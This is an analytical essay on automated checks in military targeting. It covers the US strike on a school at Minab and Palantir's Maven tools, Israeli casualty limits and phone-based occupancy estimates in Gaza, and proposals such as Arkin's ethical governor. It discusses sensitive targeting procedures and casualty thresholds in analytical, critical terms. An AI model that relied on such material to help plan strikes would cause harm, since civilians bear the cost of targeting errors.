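The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the base and the school had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2026 the US database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

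Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and noted it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times version of the story, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

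That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record was therefore probably not the only one out of date when the war began.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. A picture from about 2019 would already have shown the wall and the playground, so planners may not have needed a newer one, but someone had to check whether the old one still showed a military site.

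A monitor could easily have checked the age of the picture. The 2015 edition of the US collateral damage instruction required imagery to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. If the edition now in force has a similar limit, a program that compared two dates would have found a breach. The 2015 limit applied to estimating damage, not to identifying the target, but a recent picture obtained for the estimate would still have shown the playground.

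Vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional under US doctrine, might also have exposed the error, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

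### One reviewer for more than a thousand targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, that pace left less time for additional confirmations, and work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours. Approval had been far slower in some earlier campaigns. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approving a single target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He thinks such restrictions can also lead to deaths, and blames them for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar.

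By the time of the strike, Torpey writes, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at U.S. Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, attributes the cuts to orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

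If a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare a target with a current map and a recent picture, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours. That is two working days for ten people, or two weeks for one person working twelve hours a day. The ten minutes is a guess, and some targets, such as a radar station in the desert, need less. The school was on Google Maps, so even a quick look by someone assigned to check would probably have found it.

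Before the Iran war, Deptula also argued that tools for avoiding civilian harm would have little use in a war against China, with thousands of targets a day. He expected the most important targets to be in bunkers, away from civilians. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Iran campaign reached about 13,000 targets in its first month. One of the targets on the first day was full of children. A large, fast campaign can still include targets in towns, and those are the targets that need the check.

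### Relying on a check that nobody had specified

Maven uses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it a permanent, funded programme in March 2026. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

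Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. Torpey adds that the reason for this expectation is unclear. Users may have assumed that sources shown together on one screen had already been compared, or they may have seen language models point out contradictions unprompted in other work, but both explanations are guesses. It is also unclear whether these users handled the Minab file.

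Some invented figures illustrate the harm such a belief can do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets rest on outdated records and that staff think the software catches nine in ten of them. They would expect 18 warnings and 2 remaining errors. If the software does not check for outdated records, there are no warnings and all 20 errors remain. Suppose also that staff would find half of the errors if they checked the records themselves, leaving 10 wrong targets. If they skip that work because they trust the software, there are 20.

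The lack of warnings could have been a clue, because a real monitor of this quality would almost certainly have raised some across 1,000 targets. But an analyst who handled 25 targets would expect fewer than one warning (25 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.45) and would not find it odd to get none. Only someone who counted warnings for the whole command would have seen that there weren't any.

With a written specification, staff would have known what the absence of a warning meant. It would define how old a record can be before the program issues a warning, which sources the program compares, who receives the warning, and whether the strike waits for an answer. Without a specification, staff can still run a crude test by entering a site known to have changed and seeing whether the program issues a warning. The test needs evidence from outside the target database, because a monitor that reads only the faulty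 record will repeat its error (a shared-cause failure). Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at U.S. Central Command's headquarters, so users there could probably have found someone to ask what Maven checked.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. Palantir therefore left the government to check the records, but some government staff relied on Palantir's software to do it.

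### Palantir's Collateral Concern Check

By mid-2025, Palantir had a tool called the Collateral Concern Check that looked for civilian sites near a target. Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia explained it to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Torpey does not say whether anyone ran it on the Minab site.

The program always searches the no-strike list, and the military customer can add other data sets. The customer also sets the search radius and the number of checks staff must run between a target's nomination and the attack. At each check, the program searches these data sets for civilian places, such as schools, hospitals or housing, within that radius of the proposed target.

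Palantir's engineers accept that the no-strike list can be out of date. They suggest adding phone-location data, recent photographs, and reports from aid workers or journalists. Much of this is text, images and video that staff can't review fast enough. A related Palantir application, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans such material for signs of civilians. A user confirms or rejects each detection, and the confirmed ones can go into the next Collateral Concern Check. The engineers stress that the software informs a trained person's decision, which puts it under the power to warn, one of the four powers a monitor can have.

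The radius and the data sets both matter, as an invented example shows. The target is a warehouse. A clinic on the no-strike list is 120 metres to the east and 160 metres to the north, so its distance is:

√(120² + 160²) = 200 metres

A school that appears only on a commercial map is 100 metres away, 60 metres east and 80 metres south.

| Search radius | No-strike list only | No-strike list and commercial map |
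|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Nothing | Nothing |
| 150 metres | Nothing | School |
| 250 metres | Clinic | Clinic and school |

If a command chose to search within 150 metres and use only the no-strike list, the program would return an empty result even if a school that was not on the list stood 100 metres from the bomb. The program would have worked correctly, and staff would have followed the procedure.

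A larger radius and more data reduce misses but produce more false alarms. The search area grows with the square of the radius. If a town has 20 mapped civilian places per square kilometre, a 100-metre search finds 0.6 of them on average and a 300-metre search finds 5.7. Over 1,000 targets in such towns, the smaller radius would produce about 630 alerts and the larger about 5,700. A sensible radius would depend on the weapon, as it does in the US method for collateral damage estimation. A customer who can set any radius could also choose a small one to avoid alerts that slow down the campaign.

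### The function added after the strike

After Minab, Palantir added features to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for reasons to rule it out, and flag errors and contradictions that people may have missed. This is close to what the disappointed users had expected. The new features check whether the target itself is valid, whereas the Collateral Concern Check takes the target as given and looks for civilians around it.

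The same source said that the function has already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, but this is one anonymous remark from someone close to the project. To judge the function, a buyer would need to know how many targets it reviewed, how many of its warnings were correct, and how many bad records it passed. The buyer would also need to know how serious the anomalies were, because the word could refer to a school in the wrong database or a misspelt place name.

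Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales argument. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on 18 November, links this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Republicans had lost ground in the midterm elections two weeks earlier, and more than 120 House Democrats had written to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven played at Minab. Palantir's commercial motive is a reason to ask for results from someone other than the seller, though it doesn't make a safety feature useless.

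Maven's earlier record gives the pitch little support. On the same day, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reported that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It compares US strikes in Somalia before and after the military began using Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

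Most of that threefold rise came from the number of strikes, which rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused deaths, but they are evidence against a claim that it had visibly reduced them. They also concern a system for finding targets, but a function that re-examines targets could do better.

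### Human error and too much trust in AI

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. On that view, the error was human, because people let a record go out of date and other people approved an attack that relied on it. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor about the wider campaign similarly said that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

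This argument has considerable merit. The faulty record predated the war, and planners using paper files could have bombed the same building. Nobody has reported that Maven altered the record or misread it.

But "human error" is a poor description of much of what went wrong. The analyst who looked at the site in 2019 assessed it correctly and recorded the assessment. Others left that analyst's tool unconnected to the target database, cut the staff who look for civilians, and demanded an overwhelming first day. Those were decisions about how the organisation would work, and whether they were sound doesn't depend on whether anyone made a mistake in February 2026.

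In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also attributes the pace of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours partly to sophisticated technology and partly to the quality of the service members. If the software made that pace possible, it helps explain why people had so little time to check, even if it worked as intended. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

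The opposite explanation, that staff trusted AI too much, also has weaknesses. It comes from anonymous officials in an organisation that has reason to share the blame with a contractor, and they list it as only one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. As far as anyone has reported, the AI made no judgement about the school, so staff seem to have deferred to a judgement they imagined it had made.

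In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. It concluded that US forces failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond mere negligence", and that they acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk. U.S. Central Command took a narrower view of war crimes after Kunduz, when it said that the term usually applies to intentional acts. If the UN mission is right, a commander who expects software to verify a target still has to find out whether it does.

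### Whether either check would have caught the school

The answer depends mostly on the data that each program could reach.

| Source | What it contained about the site | Collateral Concern Check | Function added after Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | An IRGC facility | Accepts this as the target | Could notice the age of the record |
| No-strike list | Not known whether the school was on it | Always searches it | Not known |
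| Analyst's remarks from 2019 | Changes at the site | Only if someone had loaded them | Only if someone had connected the tool |
| Satellite images | Wall, separate entrances, playground | Only through a detection that a user confirmed | Only if it examines images |
| Google Maps and the school's website | A school | Only if the customer had chosen such a source | Only if it searches public sources |

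If the school was on the no-strike list, a correctly run Collateral Concern Check would have found it, and so would the comparison with the list that US rules already required. If it wasn't on the list, the check would have missed the school at any radius unless the customer had added another source that showed it, such as a public map. If the map's marker was at the school gate, 40 metres from the aimpoint, any search radius of 40 metres or more would have included it.

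Staff might still have misunderstood the alert. If a program searching around the target reported a school 40 metres from a military building, an analyst who trusted the database would assume the school was next to the target, not the target itself. Even that mistake could have saved most of the children, because the US estimation method treats a school next to a target as a reason to consider attacking when the school is empty, and the missiles struck in the morning with pupils inside. A better alert would flag the target as possibly misidentified whenever a civilian site was within a few tens of metres, and prompt the analyst to confirm what the target is.

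The newer function is more promising for this type of error, but only if it has access to the right evidence. With only the database record, it could have flagged the record's age. With the old imagery as well, it might have identified a playground. The 2019 remarks would have been the most useful evidence, because someone with access to US intelligence had already noticed the change. However, a program could have read them only if it was connected to the tool that held them. Palantir has not said publicly which sources the function can search.

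Some targeting experts favour automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly, according to The Decoder. A veto would be a bad choice, because public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could label a missile store as a school. A hold would have suited Minab well, because the target was a building that had stood for years. The commander could have struck it a day later and lost little apart from surprise, whereas in Kabul a delay might have let a car bomb reach the airport.

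Holds add up across a campaign, however. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had records older than the limit, the commander would have had to postpone those strikes or find people to examine the files before the opening attack began. At ten minutes each, the files would have taken 50 hours of work, and the command had one person left on its civilian-harm team.

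## Gaza since 2023: who sets the limits a monitor enforces

At Kunduz, Kabul and Minab, US forces mistook civilian targets for military ones. In Gaza, according to soldiers who took part, Israeli officers approved many strikes that they expected to kill civilians, because their orders allowed it. A monitor that enforced those orders would have let the strikes go ahead, so how much harm it could have prevented depended on whoever chose the limits.

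### From five to twenty

Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed 1,200 people in Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) let mid-ranking officers order strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. The New York Times reported this in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, and Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the findings. Officers could now attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the militants were alone outside. The IDF also dropped a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. From November 2023 the IDF halved the 20-civilian limit for low-level targets, but the rules remained far looser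 than before the war.

Accounts of the earlier limits differ. The Jerusalem Post, reporting the same findings, writes that in previous wars with Hamas the IDF allowed strikes only if it expected no civilian casualties, but also that officers could sometimes risk up to five and on rare occasions ten. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. For the war that began in 2023, the Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence put the ratio at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. These figures may describe different ranks, units or weeks, but they all suggest that the IDF accepted more civilian casualties in this war than in earlier ones. The IDF acknowledges that it changed its rules of engagement.

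The results are consistent with a high limit. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That count can't show how many deaths the officers had expected.

In September 2026 the journalist Yuval Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's shorthand for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, soldiers in the film say the army sets a number of acceptable civilian deaths for each potential strike on a suspected fighter, and counts a baby the same as an adult. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that the film is about orders and policies, "not deviations from them". If they are right, a program that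 checked for deviations would have found few.

### Counting people by their phones

To apply any such limit, staff need an estimate of how many civilians are in the building. The New York Times found that the IDF often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on phone use, instead of watching the building closely. A soldier described one version to The Washington Post. His unit had to estimate casualties for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, using the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower to work out how many people were in the district:

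occupancy = people now in the district ÷ people who normally live there

If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building showed green on the screen and analysts could pass it to a commander, who decided whether to bomb. The soldier objected that the method ignored phones that were off or out of power, and children who had no phones.

Suppose 20,000 people normally live in a district and the phone count suggests that 4,000 are there now. Estimated occupancy is 20 per cent, so every building is marked green, and a block that normally houses 40 people gets an estimate of 8. If half the people present have no working phone, the true occupancy is 40 per cent. People also don't leave evenly, so one block may be empty while the next still holds all 40 residents and some relatives who fled there.

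A monitor that repeated the division would also get 8 and pass the strike under a limit of 20, although 40 people in the block would exceed even that limit. To catch the error, it would need evidence about the building itself. Some was available, since two people told The Washington Post that the IDF's estimates also drew on drone footage. The soldier thought that without AI, staff might have phoned residents to ask if they were home, which he believed would have been more accurate but much slower.

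Comparing past estimates with what happened would also have helped. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported in June 2025 that the IDF was declaring neighbourhoods "green" with an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate, and had killed hundreds of civilians in recent weeks. A monitor that could only record could have stored each estimate with the later death toll, and a consistent undercount would soon have become clear. This would require someone to establish the toll, but The New York Times found that the IDF often did not review civilian harm after a strike.

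### Twenty seconds or five hours

Lavender, an IDF program, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address can raise the score. A source in Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, excerpted in Longreads (2024), says officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. At that rate, one officer could review 180 targets in an hour. The Washington Post reported that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. The two accounts may concern different steps or units.

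Software can easily time a review, but it can't determine whether the review was too short unless a rule says how long it should take or what it should include. Staff originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the IDF cut this to one at the start of the war, so a target with only one piece no longer broke the rule.

A soldier told The Washington Post that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. If the one-source rule still applied to them, a monitor could have done the most good in these cases, because a missing source is easy to detect and a hold would have forced someone to look for one. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Troops who made only the 20-second check would have fully complied with that order.

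A simpler defect, which a monitor could also have fixed, was that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew. An IDF colonel quoted in The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024) said he was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he could follow the process without understanding every part of the model. A program that blocked targets submitted without their sources would at least have given commanders traceability.

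### The Israeli military's account

The IDF describes a more careful process. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the data systems, and the IDF said these tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Five people told the newspaper that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the IDF's target bank. In Israeli descriptions of the standing procedures, AI is used only for early intelligence work, and legal advisers later check both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. In its reply to the Lavender report, quoted by the AI Incident Database, the IDF said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

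The IDF defended the looser limits to The New York Times, saying that it had consistently followed the law and that the conditions of an unprecedented conflict affect which precautions are feasible. A senior officer said that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was under threat. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* also reports the military's argument that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. Hazut (2026), in *‘NAZA’ puts the IDF on trial over Gaza*, says the film leaves out Hamas's human shields and its 800 kilometres of tunnels.

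These points help explain why expected harm in Gaza would be high under almost any rules. They explain less of the harm from attacks on low-ranking men at home. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham accepts that Hamas uses human shields but says the army usually struck suspects in their houses because it could find them more easily there.

Most of the critical witnesses are anonymous, and only a few of them reported the shortest review times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a written procedure can require an independent examination that tired soldiers skip. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded in 2024 that AI had been used more for speed than for accuracy. The evidence that the limits changed is stronger, because the IDF itself confirms that it loosened the rules.

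### The same strike under two limits

Getting soldiers to follow their rules more closely may not reduce unlawful harm, because the result depends on what the rules allow. Suppose a planned strike on a junior militant in an apartment block is accurately estimated to kill 12 civilians. A monitor that never misreads a figure or misses a breach would allow the strike if the limit were 20 civilian deaths and stop it if the limit were 5, even though everything else about the strike was the same.

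Over a series of strikes the difference adds up. Take ten proposed attacks with expected civilian deaths of 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 18, and the same perfect monitor:

| Limit per strike | Strikes that pass | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 77 |
| 10 | 7 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the force with the limit of 5 had no monitor, and its staff wrongly approved the strikes with 12 and 15 expected deaths, its total expected deaths would rise from 9 to 36. That is still less than half the total for the force that obeyed a limit of 20 perfectly. With these figures, the limit affects the number of expected deaths much more than compliance does.

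The monitor would still stop a strike with 25 expected deaths when the limit is 20. But it can reduce unlawful harm only where a strike breaks both the law and the force's own rule. When a commander raises the limit from 5 to 20, the monitor no longer stops strikes with 6 to 20 expected deaths, even though the law hasn't changed. Some of those strikes may be lawful if the target is important enough, and some strikes with fewer than 5 expected deaths may be unlawful. A toll near 20 would be very hard to justify for a junior militant, and the software's approval could make an officer less likely to question it.

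A limit per strike also does not cap the total. If officers approve 100 strikes in a day, each expected to kill 15 civilians, they put 1,500 civilians at risk without breaching it. Software would have been well suited to enforcing the daily limit that the IDF removed, because no single officer sees the running total and a program can update it after every approval.

### Deptula's case against strict limits

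David Deptula, the retired general who blames restrictive rules for the escape of the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, makes the opposite complaint. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, held back the early air war in Afghanistan. The four-star general in charge of U.S. Central Command had to approve every bomb. In Syria in 2015, planners could not attack some targets unless they were completely certain that no civilian would be harmed.

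His strongest point is that no monitor would count the deaths that result from stopping a strike. If a strict limit spares a commander who then organises an attack on a market, the program's statistics will include a prevented strike and four civilians saved, but not the people killed in the market. Suppose that the commander has a 50 per cent chance of carrying out an attack that kills 30 people, and that only this strike can stop him. Letting him go would save 4 people but lead to 15 expected deaths. Staff rarely know such odds, and it's tempting to overestimate the threat from a man they already want to kill. Still, a force that judged its monitor only by the strikes it stopped would overlook the deaths those strikes could have prevented.

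The example supports letting a senior officer override a limit when the target is exceptional, and so supports giving the monitor a hold rather than a veto. It gives little support to a limit of 20 civilians for every low-ranking fighter. Requiring complete certainty is a bad rule for the opposite reason, since no estimate can meet it and a monitor that enforced it literally would stop nearly every strike. Deptula calls software that looks for civilians "very, very useful", but he objects to the restrictions that politicians and commanders impose.

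In a war with China, though, he wouldn't use them to decide how to destroy an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. He is probably right about ships at sea, though the check would also cause little delay there because there would be nothing nearby to find. He also mentions cutting lines of communication inside China, which would presumably include railways and bridges that civilians use and that often run through cities. A Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed greatly raises the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons aimed at military targets into civilian ones. A monitor of human procedure would not catch the jamming, because the people would have done everything correctly.

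### When the rules allow more than a pilot wants to do

In 2010 Houston Cantwell, who later retired as a brigadier general, was leading two F-16s over an army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. The law and the rules of engagement allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings the fire was coming from. He and his wingman decided not to, because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings with an unknown number of people inside. The enemy fire was not hitting much, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

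A compliance monitor would have flagged neither option, because the rules allowed Cantwell to bomb or to wait. He based his decision on seeing that no vehicles were exploding and on a guess about who was in the houses. If soldiers had died in those 15 minutes, many people would judge his choice differently.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, explain why such choices matter in law as well as morally. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. A soldier can therefore hold back out of pity, or even on a whim. George Orwell did so in the Spanish Civil War, when he declined to shoot a half-dressed enemy who was running and holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target, and that neither side could hope for a last-minute change of heart. They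 object to such weapons even if the machines follow the law better than people do.

They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of human choice, and that a machine designed to show restraint would weaken their argument.

A monitor's warnings, holds and vetoes can stop a person from firing but can never force them to fire. Its records, however, could discourage restraint. If commanders searched the logs for permitted strikes that a crew had declined, a pilot like Cantwell might have to justify his mercy to someone who had only the numbers. A force could avoid this by barring the use of the records to penalise restraint.

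Gaza also shows how little protection the freedom to refrain can give. Officers there could decline to approve a strike. JTA reports that some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, while five senior officers described the prevailing mood with a phrase that means attacking an enemy without restraint. One officer told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he cleared a bombing knowing that families were going about their lives at home, with a television on or a baby crying. A limit of 5 would have been worth more to those families than the officer's freedom to refrain. Shany and Shereshevsky defend that freedom for its own sake and don't promise that people will use it well.

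### Could the supplier set the limit?

If a government sets its limits too high, the company that sells the monitor could build in stricter ones. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check already searches the no-strike list regardless of which other data the customer chooses, and a company could also refuse to accept a casualty limit above some number. But it would have to pick that number without knowing how important the target was, and the customer could use a different system. Israel's signals intelligence unit considered hiring a firm such as Palantir for data mining but built its own software.

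Suppliers have some power to withdraw their products. According to +972 Magazine, Abraham's investigations led one of the world's largest technology companies to block the Israeli military's access to its products. Blocking access can take a tool away from an army, but it doesn't change how many deaths the army's orders allow.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a company may risk by objecting. In Crootof's account, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon had by April 2026 labelled Claude Gov, the company's defence product, a supply-chain risk. Crootof sees this as punishment and a warning to other firms. The label's status may have changed since.

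She considers private companies a "structurally insufficient check". Military contractors usually have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians suffer the consequences of defects because the government shields contractors from product liability. She would rather rely on the military's own commitment to careful targeting, which the Pentagon had weakened by cutting its civilian-harm staff, and on new ways to compensate victims and hold states accountable for accidents.

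Her argument is persuasive for casualty limits. Anthropic objected to a use it thought its product was unfit for, which a developer is well placed to judge. But a developer has no special knowledge of how many bystanders a force may kill to reach a junior militant, and voters can't remove its executives if they choose badly. A supplier could more reasonably insist that its monitor log every change to a limit, with the time and the name of the person who ordered it. The government would still choose the number, but an investigator could later see who had raised it from 5 to 20, and when.

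## Weapons and targeting aids built to stop unlawful attacks

A monitor that enforces a military's own orders becomes more lenient whenever a commander loosens them, as Israeli commanders did in October 2023. Some engineers and ethicists have designed systems that would instead be limited mainly by the law of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software that stops an armed robot from firing unlawfully. Two Australian researchers later proposed a weapon that would not carry out a human order if it detected something protected at the target, and a company in Brisbane sold a version that only alerts the operator.

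### Arkin's ethical governor

The US Army Research Office funded Arkin's work on the idea that robots could one day fight more humanely than soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor" that sits between the part of a robot that chooses an action and the part that carries it out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

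The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these statements with a list of constraints. Some are prohibitions, which come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Others are obligations to fire, which come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition amounts to this:

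target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark → do not fire

The check runs in a fixed order:

1. Has someone authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need? If not, the robot may not fire.
2. Is the robot certain enough of what the target is? If not, it can move or look again.
3. Does any prohibition apply? If so, the governor blocks the shot and tells the operator why. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly troops to take a prisoner.
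4. Does any rule oblige the robot to fire? If none does, the robot continues its mission without firing.
5. Which weapon, aim and release point would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians? The robot fires only if that harm is proportionate to the target's military importance.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

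The prototype used a grid with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm to decide whether the harm was acceptable. It allowed no harm for the least important targets and "high" harm for the most important ones. The team made up these values for the demonstration, and in a real war someone would have to choose them. An army that put junior militants at the top level of importance would get much the same result as one that accepted 20 civilian deaths for each of them.

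The law protects cultural property, but it doesn't forbid every attack on soldiers near it, and it sets no minimum distance. The programmers made the cemetery rule stricter than the law and had to choose a distance. Two human rights lawyers make broader criticisms of this kind in comments published with Park's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book in *Ronald C. Arkin*. Philip Alston thinks reducing the laws of war to formulae is far more problematic than Arkin suggests. Sarah Knuckey points out that lawyers still argue about basic concepts such as direct participation in hostilities, which determines when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection.

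Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify its target accurately, and they concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a camera still can't show which side a man in ordinary clothes is on. If the governor had received the Kabul strike cell's belief about the white Corolla as a fact, it would have moved on to checking the prohibitions without questioning that belief.

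The governor is a hold with a demanding override, which makes it slightly weaker than a pure veto. In the full design, an operator can switch off a constraint, but changes to the constraints that encode the law of war need permission from two people. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) discusses such overrides along with a "responsibility advisor", software that prepares the operator to accept responsibility before the mission begins.

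All but the fourth step of this check would work equally well on a person's request to fire. The law of war never requires an attack, as Shany and Shereshevsky stress, but the convoy test included a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys. If a force applied that rule to people, the log would record a pilot who held fire out of caution as having broken the rule.

### A robot that reports soldiers

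In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin also lists six reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. The last is that a robot serving in a team with soldiers could observe everyone's conduct and report infractions. He thinks its presence alone might reduce them. He mentions this idea only briefly and gives no design for it, but it is closer to a monitor of human conduct than the governor is.

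His evidence that armies need such a witness comes from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by kicking them or destroying their property unnecessarily. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Some may have been undecided, and nobody knows how they would have acted, but a commander who relies on troops to report each other will probably miss many abuses.

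### A weapon that can refuse an order

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes "minimally-just" AI, which would only have the power to refuse an attack. People select a target in the usual way, and the weapon monitors the target area with its own sensor. If it detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender that the planners did not expect, it abandons the order, follows a failsafe instruction and logs what happened.

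The weapon turns away only if the object it detects is unexpected. Suppose the enemy stores rockets in a disused clinic with a red cross on its roof. If the planners know about the cross and have concluded that the building lost its protection, the weapon continues its attack. If the same cross appears on a building that the planners took for a barracks, the weapon turns away.

A weapon like this would catch errors like the one at Kunduz, where nobody in the chain knew that the building was a hospital, but not bad decisions by people who knew what was there. In Gaza, officers often expected families to be at home with the target, so the families' presence would not have counted as unexpected, and a family at home displays no emblem.

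### The case for a narrow veto

Galliott and Scholz contrast their narrower idea with "maximally-just" AI, which reasons about everything the law requires, including proportionality. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of the broader approach. They believe that armed forces have a moral duty to develop the narrower version, but that the broader one is optional and might do harm.

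The main argument for a short list of fixed prohibitions is that it leaves less room for fatal errors than software that has to weigh one interest against another. This is right about proportionality, because the law has no formula for it and a faster computer won't supply one. The argument is weaker on recognition, because both designs depend on software to identify what is in the picture. If the software mistakes a shop sign for a red cross, the weapon will wrongly turn away, however simple the rule is.

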